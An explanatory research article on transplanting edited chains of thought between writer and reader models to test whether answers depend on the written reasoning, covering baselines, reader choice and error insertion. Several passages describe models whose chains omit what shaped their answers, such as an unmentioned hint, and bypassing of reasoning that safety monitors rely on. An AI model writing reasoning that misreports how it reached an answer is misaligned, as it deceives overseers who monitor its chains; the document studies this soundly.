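# Transplanting edited chains of thought between models to test whether answers depend on them

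## What the test asks and how it began

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. For example, a model may be given a multiple-choice question in which 30% of Huhulians (an invented people) own at least one television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and be asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It may write that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and then pick the option marked 7.2%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a prompt alone could get off-the-shelf models to write such steps, and that the steps improved performance on arithmetic by a large margin. The paper left open whether a model that writes these steps is actually reasoning.

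Many people now read chains of thought as explanations, and safety researchers have proposed monitoring them for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses rely on the answer depending at least partly on the text. But a model can write sensible steps and reach its answer some other way, and a reader may not be able to tell this from the steps.

Transplant experiments test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. An experimenter cuts a chain short, inserts an error or swaps a step, then gives the edited chain to both the model that wrote it and a different model, and compares how often each changes its answer.

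### Two routes from question to answer

A question can influence a model's answer through the chain of thought or directly. For example, when the answer depends on the chain, the model might write "24% of 30% is 7.2%", and the 7.2% in the text determines which option it picks. Both routes can operate at once, because a model that answers after a chain normally still has the question in its context. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, point out that the model can therefore bypass the chain entirely.

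A model bypasses its written chain of thought when it reaches its answer without using the chain. For example, it might pick 7.2% from the question alone, whatever the chain contains. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) uses the word similarly, for cases in which a model writes a plausible chain but measurements of its internal states show little reliance on it.

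Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put numbers on the two routes. They borrowed causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. They started from a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its chain. Then they made an altered question, with Neptune in place of Vulcan, and obtained a chain for that too. Write Acc(Q, C) for a model's accuracy when it has question Q and chain C in its context, with Q₀ and C₀ for the original pair and Q₁ and C₁ for the altered pair. Averaged over the questions,

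indirect effect = Acc(Q₀, C₀) − Acc(Q₀, C₁)

direct effect = Acc(Q₀, C₀) − Acc(Q₁, C₀)

The indirect effect measures how much answers change when the chain is swapped and the question stays the same, so it is large when answers follow the chain. The direct effect measures the change when the question is swapped and the chain stays the same. Which effect is larger depends on both the model and the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, while GPT-4 had 21.0 and 30.0. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's indirect effect was the larger of the two, at 40.0 against 22.2.

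An answer causally depends on a chain if changing the chain's content would change the answer. If rewriting 24% as 20% makes the model give an answer other than 7.2%, its answer causally depends on that step. Causal dependence is different from faithfulness, which requires the chain to accurately report the process that produced the answer. The television chain is faithful if the model really did get to 7.2% by taking 24% of 30%. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be one that no explanation can realistically meet.

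A chain of thought can be accurate without the answer depending on it. For example, a model might do a multiplication internally, answer from that result, and also write the multiplication down. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found the reverse case in *Thought Branches*, where answers depended on chains that omitted what had shaped them. They gave a model exam questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and picked out chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When they placed the opening sentences of those chains after the same questions with no hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often.

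### Writers, readers and transplants

The writer is the model that produced the chain. Experimenters test it too, by giving its own edited chain back to it. The reader is a different model that answers with the writer's chain in its context. If Qwen3-4B writes the television chain and SmolLM3-3B answers from it, Qwen is the writer and SmolLM the reader. (The literature also calls them provider and receiver, or sender and receiver.)

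Transplanting a chain means placing it, whole or edited, in a context other than the one it was written in. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) put one model's chain between the tags that normally enclose another model's own reasoning. In their hint experiment, Macar and colleagues transplanted chains within a single model, from a prompt with the hint to one without it.

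Text is on-policy for a model if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. After "30% of Huhulians own at least one TV", the sentence "Of those, 24% own at least four" is on-policy for almost any competent model. A handwritten sentence such as "Televisions are counted in pairs, so we halve the figure" is probably off-policy for all of them. Macar and colleagues, who drew this distinction, also class sentences from another model's chain as off-policy. A model that receives a transplanted chain may therefore be working from off-policy text even before the chain is edited.

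What the model may do after receiving the text also matters a good deal. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes force-answer mode, in which the model must answer at once from the supplied text, from free generation, in which it may continue reasoning first. If the experimenter cuts the television chain just before the multiplication, a model in force-answer mode has to pick an option without writing anything more, while a model in free generation can write out the multiplication first.

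### Four tests on one model

The first experiments used a single model in both roles. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, almost all of them at the AI company Anthropic, used a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer. They sampled 100 chains for every question in eight multiple-choice sets and split each chain into sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The researchers then altered the text in four ways to test for three ways a chain might be unfaithful.

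In the early-answering test, researchers cut the chain after each sentence in turn, starting with no chain, and made the model answer immediately, which is called force-answer mode. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence of five, the other four look post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after it had settled on its answer.

The researchers also tested the same suspicion by adding mistakes to the chain. They gave a separate model, without the assistant training, the question and one sentence of the chain, and had it rewrite that sentence with an error. They then kept the chain up to that point, inserted the faulty sentence, let the original model write the rest, and asked for an answer. In the television example, the faulty sentence put the share of owners with four or more sets at 20%. The model continued from there, computed 6%, which was not among the options,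 and chose 4.67% instead. The researchers estimated that the procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained one.

Researchers used paraphrasing to test whether the benefit of a chain comes from its exact wording, which could in principle carry information that a human would not notice. A model reworded the opening sentences without seeing the question, so that it would not steer them towards the right answer, and the original model then completed the chain. The researchers did not reword whole chains because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which would have made the result trivial. Stated answers later became the basis of an objection to corruption tests in general, as in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026). Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched accuracy with the original wording on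 almost all tasks.

The filler-text test checked whether chains help only by giving the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced the chain with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on two tasks longer strings led to slightly lower accuracy than no chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a modified version of the test that replaces the entire chain with a single "...".

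For early answering and adding mistakes, Lanham and colleagues gave each task a single score. They plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain they had left in place, and took the area over the curve. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and a higher score means they changed it more often.

| Task | Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
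|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
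| ARC (Challenge) | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | Easier grade-school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

How often the chain changed the final answer varied widely, from more than 60% of the time on AQuA to less than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. A higher score doesn't always mean the chain is more useful. LogiQA ranks second in both columns even though the chain adds only about one point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag the chain changes answers but lowers accuracy overall.

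On every task, adding mistakes to the chain changed the answer more often than cutting steps did. This is surely partly because a wrong step can mislead the model as well as fail to help it. But the model also rewrote the rest of the chain after each mistake, and a rewritten chain can lead to a different answer by chance, even without a mistake. The adding-mistakes scores don't subtract the rate at which this happens.

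On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, reliance on the chain fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a larger model can often predict the answer confidently without a chain, so the chain has little effect on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later examined whether the size result holds for models in general.

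### Why bring in a second model

That explanation exposes a weakness in testing only one model. On ARC (Easy), the model scored 96% with no chain, and its answers barely changed under any edit. But almost any capable model's answers would have been as stable on such questions, so the small effect of the edits could reflect the questions as much as how this model uses its own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues conceded that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check their test results against it.

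Researchers were using a second model to judge a first model's explanations before this problem arose. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained one model to predict another's output from the question and the other model's explanation. They subtracted the predictor's accuracy when it saw only the question, and they separately scored explanations that gave away the output. Paul and colleagues had one model read another's chains almost incidentally. They tested models under 20 billion parameters on chains from GPT-4 because those models did not write good enough chains themselves.

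To test what information the text of a chain of thought carries, Viteri and colleagues trained a model to answer from its chain with the question removed, so that it could not bypass the chain. It scored 57.1% on GSM8K, against 63.3% for a comparable model that could still see the question. Its chains also helped other models, including GPT-2, which is far too weak to decode an elaborate private code, so the useful content was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

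In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) explicitly separated the model that writes a chain of thought from the model that reads it. They argued that existing evaluations of chains assume one model does both. A separate reader receives only the text, not the writer's internal state.

If the experimenter changes 24% to 20% in the television chain and the writer still picks 7.2%, there are two possible explanations. The edited words might not have mattered to any model, because the question is easy or because a later line still gives 7.2%. Or they might matter in general, but this writer had another way to reach the answer. Testing the writer alone can't distinguish these cases, but giving the same edited chain to a reader can help. If the reader also stays at 7.2%, the edit may have been too weak to change any model's answer. If the reader switches,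 the text was capable of changing an answer, and the writer's unchanged answer needs some other explanation.

The writer has no memory of composing the chain. When it gets the text back, it computes an answer from the question and the words in its context, just as the reader does. The two differ in their weights, the numbers set by training. So "another way to the answer" has to mean something that the writer's weights make possible and the reader's do not, such as solving the problem from the question alone or picking up on a cue in the writer's phrasing.

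The hypothesis is that when edits to a chain change the reader's answers more than the writer's, the writer was not relying on the edited reasoning. But a writer that is better at the task, or quicker to discard a bad step, could produce the same gap. The reader's results also need careful interpretation because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a reader that succeeds with another model's chain may be copying an answer from it, building on partial work, or using abilities the reader already had.

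## Choosing the questions, the models and what the reader sees

Before editing any chains, an experimenter has to choose the questions, pair the model that writes the chains (the writer) with another model that receives them (the reader), and decide whether the reader sees the question with the chain or only the chain. These choices largely determine what a sensitivity gap can mean. A model's sensitivity is the share of its answers that change after an edit, minus the share that change on repeated runs with no edit. The gap is the writer's sensitivity minus the reader's.

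### The question-only baseline

A model's question-only baseline is its accuracy when it has to answer without a chain of thought. Suppose Qwen3-4B picks 7.2% for the television question without a chain. If it still picks 7.2% after we edit its chain, we learn almost nothing about whether it was using the chain before the edit, because it can reach that answer without one.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the accuracy of two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 25 tasks, with and without a chain of thought. Seven of the tasks illustrate the range, with accuracy given in per cent.

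| Task | What it asks | Llama 3.1 8B, no chain | Llama 3.1 8B, chain | Qwen 2.5 7B, no chain | Qwen 2.5 7B, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 9 | 85 | 20 | 90 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Sums with several operations | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |
| Shuffled Objects (7) | Tracking seven objects through swaps | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |
| Web of Lies | Whether a person tells the truth | 51 | 92 | 58 | 95 |
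| StrategyQA | Commonsense yes-or-no questions | 64 | 75 | 69 | 74 |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 74 | 79 | 70 | 75 |
| Movie Recommendation | Which film resembles a given set | 63 | 53 | 66 | 60 |

GSM8K suits a transplant experiment because both models usually fail without a chain and usually succeed with one. Sports Understanding is a poor choice. On Movie Recommendation, the chain lowers accuracy, so an edit that damages the chain might raise it. Web of Lies has two possible answers, so Llama's 51% is about what guessing would give, and Llama has almost no real ability to answer without a chain.

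A task can suit one model and not another. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports results for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on a logical deduction task. Using a chain of thought raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 65.4% to 89.6% but barely changed the 2-billion-parameter model's, which went from 62.4% to 62.2%.

A model's average score can also stay the same while the questions it gets right change. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 800 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The model scored 90.5% both with and without a chain, but it answered 39 questions correctly only with the chain and another 39 only without it. Experimenters should therefore measure the baseline several times on each question, since a single right answer may be a lucky guess.

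Kurtulush also found that accuracy without a chain fell as questions needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed roughly level. Experimenters can therefore lower the baseline by picking questions with more steps. Kurtulush cites other researchers' finding that, on the MMLU exam questions, 95% of the benefit of chains came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the response. An experimenter using MMLU could keep only those questions. Kurtulush warns that some high baselines, such as 95% on ARC-Challenge, may partly reflect models having seen the questions in training.

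It isn't safe to borrow a baseline from another paper, because prompts and limits on output length differ between studies. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that Llama 3.1 8B scores 9% on GSM8K without a chain of thought and 85% with one, while Kurtulush reports 13.8% and 73.6%. Kurtulush let models write up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the no-chain condition, which leaves room for a short calculation.

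A low baseline may also understate what a model could do without writing a full chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied internal states from runs with a chain into runs without one, and sorted the states by whether they led to the right answer. They used these states to build a direction for each question, then rotated the no-chain run's last internal state to point along it. Llama's average accuracy over the 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, with about 19 tokens of output per question. I don't think this shows that the model could have solved the questions unaided.

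The directions came from states that the chain had produced and that the researchers had sorted using the correct answers. A single direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, which fits the idea that each question's direction added information about that question's answer.

Baselines also rise as models improve, so a question set that works for current models may be too easy for those released a year later. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated the length of mathematics problem that a model solves half the time without a chain, measuring length by how long a strong human contestant would take. The figure was 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had been doubling about every nine months as new models came out. The 3.5 minutes is rough because Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times.

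### Do larger models depend less on their chains?

Lanham and colleagues' result on model size shows how the baseline can make findings hard to interpret. As a simple measure, they counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated a high count as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But larger models might have kept the same answer because they were right both times.

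In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, researchers at the University of Utah repeated the measurement on three families of openly available models and found a similar pattern in some of them. In the Llama 2 family, larger models gave the same answer with and without a chain more often. In the Pythia DPO family, which stops at 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest models also often gave the same answer both ways, but this was because they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question was.

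To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the answer options and counted how often a model without a chain picked the same letter before and after. They then divided the original score by this rate:

normalised score = share of answers that are the same with and without a chain ÷ share of letters that are the same after shuffling

The high scores of the small Pythia models mostly disappeared, while the trend in Llama 2 remained. Across all models and tasks, the normalised score closely tracked accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). The researchers concluded that the rate of answer changes is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

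Some of that correlation comes from the formula itself, which favours accurate models. On four-option questions, a model that is always right gives the same answer with and without a chain 100% of the time, but after the options are shuffled it keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time, because the right answer has usually moved. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of 4. A model that always picks A gets 100% on both measures and one that guesses at random gets 25% on both, so each scores 1. Before normalisation the R² was only 0.025, so the 0.74 is weaker evidence than it looks. The basic objection doesn't depend on this correlation, though, because a model that already answers correctly without a chain is unlikely to change its answer when given one.

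Accuracy can distort results in the other direction too. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic measures with human judgements of which chains were unfaithful. Of the chains people marked unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the human label at least as well as any purpose-built metric, although a language model prompted to act as a judge did better. On wrong answers alone, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance. In a transplant experiment, it makes sense to report chains that originally led to right and wrong answers separately, so that a difference in accuracy isn't mistaken for a difference in reliance on the chain.

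### Questions on which answers move

An experimenter can also look for questions where the writer's answer changes as it reasons. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used an early-answering test to track the probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. If the answer depends on the chain, that probability should change along the way.

For instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length, the probability hardly changed on most of the tasks, including commonsense questions and logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. It changed more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Harder questions are therefore more promising for a transplant test, although the change on GPQA often didn't lead to a better answer.

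The kind of model also made a large difference. Distilled reasoning models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's chains, changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The distilled models were also less certain at the start, and the probability they gave their final answer often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but the jump could also occur because the last step often states the answer.

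A chain of thought may have influenced a model even if the answer doesn't change. The model might consider an alternative and then return to its first choice. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed clear shifts in probability even when its final answer stayed the same. Where an experimenter can read a model's probabilities, they are worth recording alongside the answers.

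Selecting questions in this way can bias the comparison. If an experimenter keeps only the questions on which the writer's answer changed, the writer will look sensitive to its chain because of how the questions were chosen, while the reader went through no such filter. The same screening has to apply to both models. If neither model can answer any of the chosen questions without a chain, the experiment cannot detect a writer that bypasses its chain by solving the problem from the question. A better plan is to include questions with a range of baselines and compare the two models within each baseline range. The most interesting cases are those where the writer fails without a chain but still answers correctly when its chain is damaged.

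### Which reader to use

Few experiments have compared readers directly, so the choice of reader rests mostly on reasoning from baselines. A weaker reader is useful because it can't easily solve the problem alone. If it fails without the chain and succeeds with it, the useful information was probably in the text. But a weak reader may follow any wrong step it is given, or fail to follow a correct one. If the writer can answer 90% of the questions without a chain and the reader 20%, edits will change the reader's answers more often than the writer's, even if the writer normally uses its chain.

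A stronger reader creates the opposite problem, because it may detect the inserted error or work out the answer without the chain. The writer will then look dependent on its chain by comparison, even if it made little use of the chain.

A reader of about equal ability is the best default, but the two models need to match both with and without a chain. On the Shuffled Objects task, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B score 16% and 13% without a chain, but 45% and 74% with one. If Llama changed its answer after an edit, it might just have lost track of the swaps. GSM8K is a better choice for this pair, especially if the experimenter keeps only the questions that both models fail without a chain and solve with one.

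It is harder to decide whether the reader should come from the same family as the writer. If it does, the writer's text is probably closer to what the reader would generate itself, so less of the difference will come from unfamiliar phrasing. But the reader may also have learned the same shortcuts. If both models can pick the right option from a question's wording, neither will respond to the edits, and the gap between them will be close to zero even though both answer without using the chain. A reader from another family is less likely to share the shortcut, but more of the text will be unlike what it would generate.

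Two models aren't necessarily comparable just because they share a family and size. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three Qwen-based models with 32 billion parameters each, one instruction-tuned, one distilled and one trained to reason, and these three kinds of model changed their answers at very different rates. It is safer to use at least two readers, one related to the writer and one not, and to have each model take a turn as writer. This helps separate differences between models from the effect of which model wrote the chain of thought.

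### Closed models

Outside researchers can run the full test only on models whose chains they can read and edit, which rules out many commercial models. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the reasoning text that customers see as a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form. They can return the encrypted block to continue a conversation, but they can't edit its contents, for example by changing 24% to 20%. According to Anthropic's support pages, some accounts and models also return an error if anyone has altered the messages before the block. In those cases, customers can't move even an unedited chain to a different prompt.

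OpenAI's models use internal reasoning tokens before they respond. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users report that they can get summaries of this reasoning but not the raw text, except from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

Editing a summary would be a poor substitute for editing the full chain of thought, because a model may ignore the change only because the summary left out the steps that mattered. The visible answer would also be a poor substitute. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined reasoning models that had received hints about the answer, and used keywords to check whether they mentioned the hints. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the answer text only about 28.6% of the time.

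A closed model can still serve as a reader if the experimenter pastes an open model's chain into its prompt. But the chain is then part of the user's message instead of the model's own reasoning, and the model may reason privately before it answers, so the experimenter can't tell how much of the answer came from that hidden reasoning. Outside researchers are therefore largely limited to open-weight models when they test both roles, while the companies that make closed models could run these tests on their own systems.

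### Showing or hiding the question

Hiding the question stops the reader from solving it directly and ignoring the chain. The television chain can still be used without the question because it repeats the figures 30% and 24%. A chain containing only "multiply the two percentages" would be useless, because the reader wouldn't know which percentages to multiply.

Viteri and colleagues trained models for this situation. Their model first reads the question and writes a chain of limited length, at most 100 tokens for GSM8K and 50 for ARC-Challenge. The same model then has to predict the answer from the chain alone. For each chain, it receives the reward

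R = ln p(answer | chain) − ln p₀(answer | chain₀)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer. The second term is a baseline from a frozen copy of the original model. This copy writes its own chain, chain₀, and also predicts the answer from that chain alone. If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 from its chain and the frozen model gives it 0.1 from chain₀, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. Training favours chains from which the model can predict the answer. A penalty keeps the chains close to the text the original model would have written, which discourages codes that only the model can read.

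In one example, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the question asks for the difference between their weights. The frozen model defined x and set up the equation 10x = 120, but reached its length limit before solving it. The trained model divided 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracted 12 from 120 and wrote that the difference was 108 pounds.

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings, but let it see the question as well as the chain when it answered. They then damaged each model's chains by deleting random tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, cutting text from the front or cutting text from the back, and applied each kind of damage at five levels from 20% to 100%. The last column of the table shows how much more accuracy the chain-only model lost than the second model, averaged over the kinds of damage,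 with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Before training (%) | Trained, sees question and chain (%) | Trained, sees chain only (%) | Extra loss without question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |

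Viteri and colleagues also had the models continue Wikipedia articles, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct text dropped when the chain was damaged. The chain-only model's extra drop grew from 0.235 at 20% damage to 0.981 at 100%. They interpret these results as evidence that their training makes a model's output depend causally more on its chain.

The comparison can't establish that, because the two models differ in more than their training. Only one of them can still read the question after the chain is damaged. At 100% deletion, the chain-only model has nothing left to work from, so its performance should drop more. The two models also write different chains, so the damage falls on different text.

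Baselines, meaning accuracy with no chain, explain some of the differences between tasks. In Kurtulush's tests, Llama 3.1 8B had a baseline of 82.2% on ARC-Challenge, so a model that sees the question can often answer without the chain, and the extra loss is largest there. On GSM8K, where the baseline was 13.8%, seeing the question helps much less and the extra loss is small. MMLU doesn't fit this pattern, with a baseline of 68.8% but an extra loss of only 4.4 points. This may be because the chain-only model began 13 points behind on MMLU and had less accuracy to lose.

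On the addition task, the model that could see the question was slightly more sensitive, by 1.5 points. Replacing 20% of the characters already cost both models about half of their correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that a conflict between the correct numbers in the question and the garbled sums in the chain may be harder to resolve than the garbled sums alone. Because the difference is so small, this explanation is only a guess.

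Testing both trained models with and without the question, on the same damaged chains, would separate the effect of training from the effect of seeing the question. If the model trained on chains alone was still more sensitive to the damage when it could see the question, that would be good evidence that training had changed how it uses a chain.

The paper's transfer experiment used Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 as readers. Llama's GSM8K chains became more useful to all three as Llama's training progressed. On the Wikipedia task, Mistral's chains became more useful to Llama in the same way. Some of the benefit may come from copying, since the frog chain ends with the answer, 108.

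Viteri and colleagues used only intact chains in their transfer experiment. They damaged chains that Mistral wrote for the addition task, but gave them back to Mistral and never to another model, so they did not measure the sensitivity gap between a writer and a reader.

In a transplant test of how models normally use their chains, both the writer and the reader should see the question, because the writer had it when producing the chain and would normally have it when answering. A second round with the question hidden from both can show how much of the answer is recoverable from the chain alone. Hiding the question only from the reader would make the reader more sensitive to the edits for a reason unrelated to who wrote the chain.

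## Making the edited chains and checking them

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8, and half of the remaining pens are blue. To count the blue ones, a model might write "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. Half of 28 is 14." An experimenter can edit these steps in several ways, and each edit implies a particular answer for a model that follows the text.

| Edit | Text the model receives | Answer if it follows the text |
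|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. Half of 28 is 14. | 14 |
| Cut after the second step | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. | 14 |
| Local error | 3 × 12 = 38. 36 − 8 = 28. Half of 28 is 14. | 14 |
| Error carried forward | 3 × 12 = 38. 38 − 8 = 30. Half of 30 is 15. | 15 |
| Steps from a sibling problem with 4 boxes | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 8 = 40. Half of 40 is 20. | 20 |

After the cut, a model gets 14 whether it uses the 28 or ignores the text and solves the problem itself. A model that answers 28 may just have copied the last number in the text.

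The local error is the easiest edit to misinterpret. The later steps never use the 38, so a model that reads the chain to the end may well answer 14. That answer is therefore not evidence that the model ignored its chain.

In the last two edits, a model that follows the text reaches a different answer from one that solves the problem itself. A model can catch the 38 by redoing one multiplication, but the sibling chain's arithmetic is all correct, so to notice that edit the model has to compare the 4 with the number of boxes in the question.

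### Predicting the wrong answer

If an edit leads to a predictable wrong answer, the experimenter can distinguish models that followed the edited text from models that just got confused. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute that wrong answer exactly. Each problem puts four letters in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different one and let the model continue. The model could then follow the edit, return to the true sequence (a repair), end at some other wrong arrangement, or give no readable answer.

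The smallest base model, Qwen3 0.6B, followed the edit 16% of the time, repaired it 4% of the time and ended at another wrong arrangement 77% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter base model followed it 97% of the time and almost never repaired it. If Xin had counted only runs that missed the right answer, the two models would have looked nearly the same, at 96% and almost 100%, even though the small model had mostly lost track of the boxes.

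The number of possible answers matters too. Xin's task has 24 possible final arrangements, so a random guess matches the prediction about 4% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark that gives models flawed reasoning on seven kinds of task, counts only cases where the inserted reasoning supports a different answer from the model's own. Otherwise, an unchanged answer is ambiguous and a changed one could have an unrelated cause. In a transplant test, the predicted wrong answer should differ from the answers the writer and the reader each give with the unedited chain. If the reader already answers 15 to the pens question, an error that leads to 15 can't show whether the reader relied on the edited chain.

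### Carrying the error forward

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, give an exact definition of an error carried forward. They wanted training data for models that score reasoning step by step, but the definition works here as well. Write the correct chain as s₁, …, s_T and the edited chain as s′₁, …, s′_T, with the error at step k. Then:

- before the error, the chains are identical, so s′_t = s_t for every t < k;
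- s′_k does not follow from the question and the steps before it;
- every later step applies the original rule to the edited values.

In the pens chain the error is at step 1. The later steps still subtract 8 and halve the result, but they start from 38.

The second condition needs checking because an edit can look wrong and still be valid. If an editing model replaced the second step with "12 − 8 = 4, and 4 + 24 = 28", the step would still be correct, because it takes all 8 pens from one box and then adds the other two boxes. Chi and Wang use a symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, and reject an edit if the prover can still derive the new step from the earlier ones. For structural errors, such as using a rule backwards, they check the structure instead, because the conclusion may happen to be true.

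Xin also distinguishes errors that the question contradicts from states that are wrong but possible. A wrong sum in a mathematics chain conflicts with numbers in the question, so a capable model can recompute it. Xin argues that a model can recover from a wrong arrangement of boxes only by silently redoing every swap from the start. This seems too strong, since the edit leaves the previous arrangement in place and the model could redo just one swap from there. An experimenter could make recovery harder by also changing the earlier arrangements, which is closer to using a whole sibling chain.

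### Who writes the error

Editing by rule is the most reliable method where a suitable rule exists. The rule can compute the later steps and the predicted answer, and it makes the same kind of edit for every model. But rules work best on arithmetic, formal logic and puzzles, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many of the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

The writer model can also generate the error, which keeps the phrasing close to its own. In a transplant test, though, the false step would then be more on-policy for the writer than for the reader, and that alone could create a sensitivity gap between them.

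A third model avoids that bias, and most published experiments use one. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had Qwen 2.5 32B write edits for the chains of nine reasoning models. Several of the nine are built on Qwen models, so even a third model may be more closely related to some of the tested models than to others.

The published instructions for these editing models produce quite different edits. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, generated flawed reasoning to train a model that scores reasoning quality. For mathematics, they told the editing model to insert an error in one to four places, preserve most of the wording and "update any downstream calculations so the reasoning remains self-consistent". They also required the implied answer to differ from the correct one and told the model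 not to add a separate line with the final answer. These instructions should turn 36, 28, 14 into something like 38, 30, 15. For code, they told it to make small local changes and leave everything else alone where possible. Applied to the pens chain, those instructions can produce 38, 28, 14.

Their list of mathematical errors includes using the wrong operation, dropping a condition and stopping too early. In the pens problem, adding the 8 pens instead of subtracting them gives 22, forgetting them gives 18, and stopping after the second step gives 28. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring chains, also uses reordered logic. Halving the pens before subtracting 8 gives 10. Because these errors lead to different answers, an experimenter can tell which one a model followed. Han, Shi and colleagues also include general filler with no useful mathematics, which works better as a control because it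 doesn't imply any particular wrong answer.

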